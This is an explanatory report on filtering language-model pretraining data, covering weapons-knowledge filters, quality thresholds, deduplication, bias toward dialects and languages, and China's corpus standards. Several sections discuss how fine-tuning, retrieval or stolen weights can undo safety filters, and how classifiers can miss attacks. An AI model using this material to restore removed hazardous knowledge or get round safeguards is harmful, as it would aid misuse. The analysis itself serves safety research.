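Filtering can be the "most tamper-resistant" safeguard and still be "cheap to undo", because the first phrase compares it with other safeguards and the second compares the price of undoing it with an attacker's budget. If 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, the 300 steps that might defeat a post-training safeguard cost $1.50. A filter that takes 10,000 steps to defeat raises the price more than 30-fold, but $50 is still a small sum. *Deep Ignorance* similarly concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

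An attacker needs suitable text as well as computing power, and Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding that text. This omission hardly matters for viral proteins, since most of the data is in public databases, but it could matter a great deal for weapons. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to compile, even though they contain only harmless proxy material, and *Deep Ignorance* predicts that truly dangerous text would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

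Filtering is therefore most useful when the removed knowledge is scarce and scattered, and least useful when a single download can replace it. For an open-weight developer, it is a sensible first layer that stops casual users and accidents, but it can't by itself justify releasing a model that would be dangerous with the knowledge restored. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Their results partly support controlling data, because models that had not trained on a given family of viruses did not readily learn about it from data on other families.

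O'Brien has become more pessimistic since 2025. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the paper had been too optimistic and should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for open models. He had played down attacks that supply the missing information because he thought someone who already has it gains little from a chatbot. He no longer believes this, because AI agents now speed up his own experiments enormously even though he knows how to program. He wants developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt. He thinks this requires scientific advances that more money for existing methods won't produce.

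### The dispute over closed models

The developer of a closed model can keep attackers away from the weights and check every request, so it has less need of a filter. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged its appeal: no trick can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, and thieves who stole the weights wouldn't get it either. But he gave several reasons against it:

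- Removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do.
- Broader filtering had mixed results. Making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists.
- Models increasingly use tools to do their own research, so what they remember matters less. Anthropic tried to filter for this as well but did not get enough assurance.

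Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. The company can update the classifiers when a new attack appears, whereas changing a pretraining filter requires retraining the model. Jerry Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers on how developers control their AI systems.

O'Brien welcomed the explanation but thought it left out too much to settle the question. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own work, this replacement had prevented most of the damage to the models' knowledge of ordinary biology. He asked how much harmless knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic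 tasks designed by experts. He also wondered whether Anthropic had run the large experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

In Anthropic's only detailed published result, from a 2025 experiment, filtering lowered accuracy on weapons questions only slightly, which fits Jerry Wei's account quite well. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger effect, but it used a blunter filter, weaker models and textbook questions. The two sides may also be measuring different things, since a filter can lower a model's exam score almost to chance and still leave it able to help a user who lets it search the web.

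The search problem leads to a more general argument against filtering the training data of closed models. Even if a filter worked perfectly, a model with a search tool could find the missing facts and reason about them, so the developer would need to monitor what the model reads and writes. If that monitoring works, the filter is redundant, and if it fails, the model can still get the facts despite the filter.

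The argument is strong for information that is easy to find, but it assumes that safeguards either work or fail completely. A classifier that misses one attack in a thousand leaves less risk if the model has also learned less about weapons. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without classifiers. A search tool finds only what is online and clearly written, while a model trained on thousands of scattered documents may have combined them in ways no single page does. Jerry Wei's main objection was the harm to science, and none of these points shows that the benefits of filtering outweigh it.

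To avoid that drawback, O'Brien has suggested that a developer pretrain one model on filtered data and offer it to more than 99% of its users. The developer would then train a copy further on the removed text and give registered biologists access to the copy. Filtering is easy to reverse, which is a weakness in an open model but would be an advantage here, because the second version would cost far less than a second full training run. *Deep Ignorance* proposes a simpler arrangement, in which only trusted users' models can access a restricted database.

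### What developers say about their filters

Several large developers say they filter training data for safety, but the *Deep Ignorance* team found no precise details in any developer's statement. The blog post on *Deep Ignorance* cites OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and the team also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Maiwald and colleagues list Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 among the released models whose developers filter. Some of the statements concern harmful content in general, which may not include weapons material.

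Anthropic mentioned filtering Claude Opus 4's training data, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain CBRN weapons, so it activated stricter protections as a precaution. Without figures on the filtering, an outsider can't tell whether the filter was narrow, whether it failed, or whether the model would have been much more dangerous without it.

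Statements about newer models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's public summaries, are no more detailed. According to O'Brien, the Chinese company Moonshot says it filtered data to limit a new Kimi model's hacking ability, but he considers the results on its private tests weak. Because that claim concerns hacking, it is not evidence about CBRN filtering.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they removed. Evo 2's developers named the group of viruses whose genomes they excluded, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed a large set of viral proteins and reported the effect. Naming the category allowed outside researchers to test whether the exclusion had worked. Without publishing anything dangerous, a language model developer could likewise name the broad categories it filtered, give the share of documents removed at each stage, and compare scores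 with and without the filter.

### Removable weights, marked text and active suppression

Three newer methods try to improve on filtering. Roland and colleagues proposed one of them, removable modules, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also describes. Each module consists of extra neurons in every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, it can use everything it has learned to predict the text, but only the virology module's weights change. Deleting that module after training removes most of what the model learned from virology papers.

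One training run yields 16 versions of the model, because each of four fields can be switched on or off. The method worked as well as filtering at all seven model sizes tested. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, so if a model were released openly, users could reverse the removal with little fine-tuning, as they can with filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

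Marking keeps the hazardous text and makes the model's answers depend on a hidden marker. *Mark, Don't Erase* tested this on five existing models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, so marking doesn't require pretraining from scratch. In the main model tested, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refused most of them. Its average on general questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the biology score further, to 1.9%, but it also lowered the general average to 47.9%.

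When the model had to answer in its own words, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, and judges found usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of its responses, compared with 45% before treatment. It also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48.2% after plain refusal training. Models that had retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering ordinary ones. This is similar to the result of the experiments on toxic text, and it is an argument against filtering a closed model's training data.

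Active suppression trains a model to be worse at predicting the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi tested it on medical text, their stand-in for weapons material. They filtered out the text, then used some of the removed documents for one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. In a model with about a billion weights, restoring the ability to predict medical papers then took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. In their smallest model, it took only three times as much, so the method may work better in larger models. Suppression reduced general abilities slightly and ability in biology somewhat more.

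The absolute numbers are much less impressive. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a model protected by filtering alone needed only 0.1 million tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. With suppression, it took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what the model had originally trained on. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but that paper tested whether models could answer questions. A field's facts are harder to relearn than the style and vocabulary that help a model predict its papers.

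Suppression also makes a filter's mistakes more harmful. A harmless paper that the classifier wrongly flags is normally just left out of the training data, but under suppression the model may be trained against it. The method also needs the removed documents during training, so a developer that chooses it can't delete them straight away.

An open-weight developer would gain the most from suppression if the results hold in larger models and for real weapons knowledge, which nobody has shown. Removable weights look more promising for a closed model with vetted users. Marking is the easiest to try because it starts from a finished model, but it works only if the developer keeps the weights secret.

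### The censorship objection

*Position*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, warns that censors can also use pretraining filters. It ranks these filters as the most demanding form of control over a model, because they require access to the whole training process, but also as the most fundamental. Users can sometimes get around a model's refusal, but they can't get it to recall an event that was missing from its training data.

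Ball and Hackemann point to China, where AI companies remove "problematic" material from their training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords, according to a 2024 Financial Times report. Western models have also shown signs of self-censorship when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script was published under state control.

Ball and Hackemann consider two replies. One is that governments have simpler tools, such as banning foreign models outright, as China has done. The other is that courts and constitutions in democracies restrain governments and companies. They answer that such restraint requires a state willing and able to enforce its rules, and that American free-speech law might protect a company that slants its own model. They don't want safety research to stop, because unprotected models would help criminals and terrorists. They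 call for independent audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competition that users can go elsewhere.

The evidence on tampering supports another reply, which Ball and Hackemann do not make. If a government filtered a massacre out of an open-weight model, people elsewhere could restore the knowledge for perhaps $100 of computing, using text found in any good library. Weapons knowledge is much harder to collect, so a filter that can be reversed with the right text hinders a would-be poisoner more than a historian. This does little for people who can only use a closed, state-approved chatbot. The reply would also be weaker if researchers made removal permanent, because a model that nobody could retrain on weapons might be equally hard to retrain on history.

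## Setting a minimum quality for training text

A quality floor is the minimum standard that a document or source must meet to stay in the corpus. Most of the text that developers discard is spam, text with garbled formatting, duplicates such as extra copies of a press release, or prose from which a model learns very little. Most of it is neither illegal nor dangerous.

In this section, one text is of higher quality than another if a model trained on it does better on tests. People can't reliably judge this by reading. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 baseline experiments and concludes that human judgements had only limited value for identifying good training text. Developers therefore choose the minimum quality by experiment.

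In a trial, the developer trains small models that are identical except for their data. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) did this at each stage of building Hugging Face's FineWeb. Their trial models had 1.71 billion weights, and most trained on about 28 billion tokens. For each version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores on eight tests, to reduce the influence of a lucky sample. Training more than 70 models took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips.

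The method works only if data that helps a small model also helps a large one. Li, Fang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten curation methods at several model sizes. Scores from models with 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from models with 6.9 billion. With 1.4 billion weights, the correlation rose to 0.96. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, the company Reflection reported little signal in models that use fewer than half a billion weights per token. About a billion weights is a reasonable minimum for a trial.

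### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

The filters that need the least compute are rules about a page's form. Many developers start with the rules used for MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model. These limit a page's length and repetition and require common words such as "the" and "of". Penedo and colleagues applied these rules, a blocklist and a language check to 96 Common Crawl releases, leaving about 36 trillion tokens.

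A filtering rule can raise test scores but remove too much text. C4, an older public corpus, leaves out every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one by one, this one gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a passage, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together did better and removed only about 7%, so the team adopted only those.

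Rules designed for prose work much worse on technical pages, which are full of symbols, short lines and repeated expressions. Reflection tested the standard MassiveText-style rules on the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam, and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each group, or 1.8 trillion in total. It had avoided this loss by first sorting pages by subject with three small classifiers, then developing separate rules for each subject.

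To compare possible rules, Reflection had a language model score a few thousand random pages per subject from 0 to 4. It then calculated each rule's efficiency:

efficiency = (average score of what the rule keeps − average score of everything) ÷ share of tokens removed

Suppose the average page scores 1.5. One filtering rule removes 20% of the text and raises the average to 1.7, an efficiency of 1 (0.2 ÷ 0.20). Another removes 5% and raises the average to 1.6, an efficiency of 2 (0.1 ÷ 0.05), so the developer should try that rule first. Deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

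### Near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find by hashing. The usual way to find near copies is MinHash, which tolerates small differences and does not compare every document with every other.

A program splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the share of their distinct runs that appear in both. A hash function assigns every run an apparently random number, and the program records each document's smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is *s*. Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions and divided each document's 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8. They treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one band.

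With *b* bands of *r* numbers, the chance of catching a pair follows in four steps:

- All the numbers in one band match: s^r
- That band fails to match: 1 − s^r
- Every band fails: (1 − s^r)^b
- At least one band matches: 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For two documents that are 75% alike, the probability that a single band matches is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. All 14 bands fail to match about 23% of the time, so the method detects the pair about 77% of the time. For documents that are 80% alike, the probability for a single band is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, and the method detects the pair about 92% of the time.

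RefinedWeb, an earlier public corpus, used 450 bands of 20. The same formula gives the chances for both:

| Similarity | FineWeb, 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 56% | 30% |
| 75% | 77% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 85% | 98.8% | Almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate duplicates from merely similar pages more sharply, but they need 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo and colleagues used 112, accepting more errors near the similarity threshold to save computing and storage. Their method also groups linked matches, so if pages A and B both match C, it keeps only one of the three, even if A and B are not very alike.

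Removing more duplicates does not always produce better models. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 releases together, starting with the newest. The oldest releases lost up to 90% of their text, and models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. The team then trained one model on what was left of a 2013 release and another on what had been removed from it, and found that the removed text was better. Useful pages tend to stay online and appear in later releases, so deduplication had deleted the 2013 copies and left advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each release separately left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

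The failure left the team with a better and a worse version of the same release, so they compared the two on more than 50 statistics and looked for cut-offs that separated them. They tested 16 cut-offs and kept three. These rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if too much of its text is in repeated lines. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. For the last rule, the paper's text gives a cut-off of 0.1 but a table gives 0.01, so anyone who copies it should check the released code.

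The number of copies of a document is a clue to its quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion weights on different selections from a corpus that still contained many duplicates. A random selection scored an average of 44.4 on 22 tests. Removing all duplicates before selecting lowered the score to 41.7. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven copies raised it to 45.8, even though this discarded more than 96% of the documents. A developer should therefore record how many copies of each document it found before deleting the duplicates.

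A developer can then decide how often the model sees each document. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed accidental duplicates, then repeated documents according to their quality score, up to five times for the best. The model's average score rose from 34.1 to 41.2. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise a text, which is a legal risk if other courts agree with the Munich court that memorised lyrics are copies. A policy can limit repeats for songs, poems and other works that users might try to extract.

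Small trials are a poor guide to deduplication because a small sample can contain few duplicates even when the full corpus contains many. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times, and found that almost every document in a random sample of one billion tokens was unique. They used 350 billion tokens for their most important deduplication trials.

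### Choosing a threshold for a quality score

After applying filtering rules and removing duplicates, most developers score the remaining pages with a classifier. Two corpora from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, established the current approach.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb, and rounded its scores to whole numbers. They then filtered FineWeb at several minimum scores and trained models on 28 billion tokens from each version. A minimum of 3 gave the best average benchmark score.

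Training on 350 billion tokens then confirmed the choice of threshold. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter removed 91% of the text, leaving 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. At the chosen threshold the classifier had an F1 score of 82%, but this measures agreement with Llama, not with teachers.

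DCLM-Baseline came from Li, Fang and colleagues, who began with 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text. They compared seven ways of selecting pages after the usual rules. The winner was a fastText classifier. It beat asking a language model whether each page was helpful, and it is far cheaper. They then varied the examples of good text used to train the classifier and the share of pages it kept, using models with 6.9 billion weights and 138 billion tokens:

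| Examples of good text | Pages kept | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The 22-test average is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU scores are plain percentages, and guessing gives 25%, so the models at 24% did no better than guessing. The choice of examples mattered more than the threshold. Replacing the conventional mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages with instructions and simple explanations added 3.5 points, while tightening the threshold from 20% to 10% added 2.3.

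The quality filter for DCLM-Baseline kept the top 10% of documents. After this and the earlier steps, 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens remained, less than 2%. A model with 7 billion weights trained mainly on this text, with some code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much training computation.

A developer that runs such trials needs to know how large a difference to trust. Reflection first trains models of several sizes with its existing recipe and fits a curve to the results, L = aC^b + c, where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computation used, and a, b and c are constants. If a model trained on newly filtered data reaches a certain error with 100 units of computation, and the curve predicts that the old recipe would need 112, the filter has a compute efficiency of 1.12. Reflection ignores changes of less than 5%,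 because different random starting points and samples can produce them.

The rest of the mixture should also stay fixed. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), every trial uses the same mathematics (10%) and Python code (20%), and only the web text in the other 70% changes. Each trial trains a model with a billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which takes about two days on eight H100 chips. Trials this small make it practical to test several thresholds.

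### Reviewing small collections directly

Some valuable collections are small enough for people to review in full, though billions of pages would be too many. At two minutes a chapter, one person would need about 210 working days to check 50,000 textbook chapters. A team could share that work, or have a large language model read every chapter and send the doubtful cases to people.

Because human judgement predicts training value poorly, reviewers should look for faults they can recognise, such as missing pages, scrambled formulas and wrong answers. They can also look for odd classifier scores. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 highest- and 25 lowest-scoring documents, then the documents whose rank changed most between classifiers. This check takes an afternoon and shows whether a classifier is rewarding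 content, grammar or the absence of symbols.

### What later recipes changed

A single classifier misses good pages that don't resemble the examples it was trained on. For *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Nvidia combined several classifiers and added text that a model had rewritten. The full corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, with four times as many unique tokens of real text as DCLM-Baseline. In trials with one trillion training tokens, models trained on the full corpus performed about as well as those trained on DCLM-Baseline, and models trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU. *GneissWeb* (2025) similarly combines DCLM's classifier with a second one trained on model-written text and pages that a model had rated as educational.

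Other developers stopped applying the same minimum quality to all subjects. Ettinger and colleagues ranked Olmo 3's pages by quality within each topic, so a page about gardening was compared only with other gardening pages. Reflection goes further by varying its rules as well as its scores by subject.

Developers also raise the minimum quality as training proceeds. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on the top 50% of pages by educational score in one phase and the top 35% in the next. The training software applied the threshold while loading the data, so the developers didn't need a separate copy of the corpus for each phase. A policy for such a system has to record the threshold for every phase, because the stored corpus will not show which pages were used in training.

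*IMU-1* (2026) gives the thresholds for a small model, on scales that run to 5 for web pages:

| Source | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Above 2.75 | Above 3.2 |
| Model-written textbooks | Above 2.0 | Above 2.3 |
| PDFs | Above 1.75 | Above 2.1 |
| Python code | Above 3.75 | Above 4.1 |
| Mathematics | Above 3.7 | Above 4.1 |

The numbers are not comparable across all the rows because code, for instance, has its own classifier. A policy that requires "a quality score of at least 3" is meaningless unless it names the classifier.

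### Strict filtering or more text

A strict quality minimum that suits a short training run may be wrong for a longer one, because the model has to repeat the remaining text more often. FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are more than enough for a model that trains on one trillion. A run of 10 trillion tokens would need nearly eight passes over them, and a run as long as Beam's, 23.8 trillion, would need about 18.

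In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Fang and colleagues tested whether strict filtering is worthwhile when it means models must repeat the data. They compared DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of documents chosen by a classifier, with the full set from which those documents were chosen. One group of models made up to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, while the other processed the same number of tokens in a single pass over the larger set. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline performed better at every computing budget tested, the largest of which covered a model with 12.6 billion weights trained on 252 billion tokens.

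It did better only after the team increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents. The table gives the largest model's average score out of 100 on the 22 tests when trained on the strict set.

| Passes | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
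| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Even with the best setting, training for ten passes over the strict set scored 2.7 points lower than training for one pass over fresh text of the same quality. The strict set still gave better results than the larger set because its text was so much better to begin with. Fang and colleagues expect a few passes over the larger set to work better when a developer has far more computing power than data.

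A common rule of thumb, from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, is that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on fresh text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives a theoretical reason not to treat four as a fixed limit. Suppose K passes over N examples work as well as one pass over E × N examples. For the first few passes, E is about equal to K, so each pass is worth nearly as much as new data. E then levels off, but at a higher value when N is larger. The proof covers linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. Experiments with German text in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) also suggest that four is not a fixed limit, since models continued to improve well beyond four passes over a strictly filtered set.

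Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computation, models do best on unfiltered text. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text. The filters ranged from a requirement for common English words, which kept 50.4%, to the full DCLM recipe, which kept 2.1%. They then trained models of many sizes until the models stopped improving or the budget ran out. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the raw text.

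Large models also tolerated junk text added on purpose. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, and with enough training, a model with 330 million weights did better than without them. Scrambled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "capital" in a sentence about Paris. The researchers expect false statements in otherwise normal text to be more harmful. However, a brief search of the web data in four subjects found at least ten times as many passages supporting the right answer to a test question as contradicting it.

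These results conflict less with those of Fang and colleagues than they seem to. Fang and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens, whereas Mohri and colleagues asked which data was best regardless of how much compute training used. They estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and they extrapolated it from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. Their experiments support lowering the minimum quality as compute budgets grow, but they don't justify dropping quality filters today. They also aren't evidence against filters for illegal material, personal data or weapons, which serve a different purpose.

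Ordinary trials don't reveal this problem because they are too short to repeat any data. A model trained on 28 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu never repeats text, so a strict quality floor looks better in the trial than it will in the full run. Reflection corrects for this by reducing the data in proportion to the trial. Beam made an average of 2.3 passes over its code, so each trial model gets a sample of code small enough to make 2.3 passes too. Any developer that expects to repeat data should do the same before choosing a floor.

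### Textbook style and lost dialects

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on ratings of how useful a page would be in school. As a result, FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) questions whether such classifiers recognise educational value or just a style of writing.

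Penedo and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
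| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labelled as white | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets labelled as African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Both models were much worse at predicting the African American English tweets, and the filter widened the gap. Perplexity on these tweets was 2.5 times as high as on the other tweets before filtering and 3 times as high after it. Part of the loss is unrelated to dialect, since tweets in general rarely look like textbooks. But people who write in a dialect that the model predicts badly may also get worse answers from it. Penedo and colleagues did not test this.

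The usual trials would not reveal this loss. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, so a developer that sets its minimum quality by those scores will favour text that resembles exams and textbooks. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a quality classifier could improve test scores without making models better at predicting high-quality text.

Separate floors for each topic help keep subjects in the corpus, but they don't protect dialects, because a gardening post in dialect still competes with gardening articles in standard English. In every trial, a developer can also measure perplexity on samples of dialect, informal writing and customer messages, and reject any floor that raises it on one of them by more than a set amount. The written policy should specify that amount, because otherwise the team will tend to accept whatever increase comes with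 the best exam score.

### Smaller languages

A filter that looks for unusual text can wrongly flag an entire language as noise. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) score documents by how common their tokens are in the corpus and discard those with scores furthest from the middle. Their method took 15 minutes to filter 6 billion tokens, whereas filtering by perplexity took 216 GPU hours. Models trained on the text their method kept also did slightly better on average.

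When Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese text into an English corpus at 1% of its size, the filter flagged nearly all of it. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese about as often as random selection would. They consider flagging rare languages an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a tiny amount of text. That is reasonable for stray Chinese pages in an English corpus, but it would work against a developer such as Anthropic, which deliberately included Basque and Breton. The remedy is to separate languages before filtering and compare each document only with others in its own language.

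Keeping a percentage of text that works for English may leave too little in other languages. In the trials for *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers*, models were trained on 103 billion tokens, and normally each token was used at most twice. For Arabic, keeping the best 10% of the text meant repeating it ten times, and keeping 20% meant five times. Developers with little text in a language should therefore start with a low minimum quality and raise it only if results improve in trials in that language. They also need tests written in the language, since English exam scores can't show whether a filter has damaged a model's Arabic.

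### Text written by models

Quality classifiers are poorly suited to judging model-written text. An educational classifier gives high scores to lessons with an introduction, examples and exercises, and a model can produce any number of these. A high score is only weak evidence that a lesson is correct. Classifiers trained on model-written examples, like the second one in *GneissWeb*, may score such text even higher.

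*IMU-1* sets a lower minimum score for model-written textbooks than for web pages on the same classifier, although generated textbooks should score well more easily. A developer could defend the lower minimum if trials supported it, but it is not a check on accuracy. For generated text, the minimum standard should include running the code, checking the mathematics, and comparing rewritten pages with their sources for added or altered facts.

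A policy can also limit the share of the corpus that is written by models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares parts of Nemotron-CC using 7-billion-parameter models. Training on synthetic text alone worked nearly as well on average as training on a mixture of high-quality real pages and generated questions and answers (60.6 against 61.3), but the gap on MMLU was larger (55.4 against 58.6).

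These checks work only if the developer knows which text a model wrote. The developer can label its own synthetic data as it creates it, but a crawler also collects articles that other people published without disclosing that a model wrote them. Mohri and colleagues used web text from before 2023, which probably contains little model-written text, and they don't know whether larger amounts would do harm. They expect fluent articles with invented facts to be the most damaging kind of text, and a classifier that rewards clear, orderly prose is likely to let such articles through.

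## Checking a corpus against a written standard

Most developers choose their own quality thresholds and need no outside approval for them. In China, however, national standards set how much illegal content a training corpus may contain and how many items people must read to check it.

### China's numerical limits

The limits first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Two national standards followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation's service standard, GB/T 45654, is also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) and covers everything from training data to users' complaints. The agency's data standard, GB/T 45652, is titled *Security specification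 for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

The procedure is much the same in all three:

- Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source.
- After collecting, it samples the data again and excludes the source from training if the share is above 5%.
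- It filters all the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
- People then read at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

TC260 asked for a sample of 4,000 items from the whole corpus. The service standard sets the sample at 4,000 items of each data type, so a developer that trains on text, images and audio would need 12,000. The standard's sampling check is in an appendix marked "for reference", whereas its 5% limit is in the main text.

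A source can be a domain name, a company that supplies data, or an open dataset. The choice matters because an extremist forum would fail if counted as its own source but would barely affect the average of a large web crawl. The data standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text, for example. A web corpus draws on far more domains than that. A developer could meet this requirement by counting a whole crawl as one source, but the 5% limit would then not exclude individual bad websites.

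### What counts as illegal

The standards list 31 risks in five groups. The 5% limit applies to the 29 risks in the first four groups. These groups cover political and social content, discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, including breaches of privacy. The fifth group covers inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information.

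The first group includes pornography and promoting terrorism, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft of the data standard and notes in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A foreign newspaper could therefore exceed the 5% limit because of its reporting on China. Developers that use foreign data must also combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data.

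ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes political censorship as the standard's bottom line. The recommended tools fit this description. Under the standard, developers should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The list should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. The other groups have no such minimum.

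Reviewers cannot judge every risk from the text alone. A licensed copy of a novel and a pirated one contain the same words, so a reviewer checking for infringement also needs the purchase record. Personal information has a separate check, and the 4% allowance does not apply to it. In a sample of at least 4,000 items, every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal justification.

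The 31 risks do not include technical knowledge of weapons, so a corpus could pass the 96% check with all its weapons material still in it. TC260 separately told providers in 2024 to pay attention to the danger that AI could help someone create biological or chemical weapons. According to ChinaTalk, the draft of the national standard dropped that reference.

### Legal force in China

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Companies can choose whether to follow these standards, whereas those with the prefix GB alone are mandatory (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). But China Briefing, a publication for foreign investors, reports that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding law.

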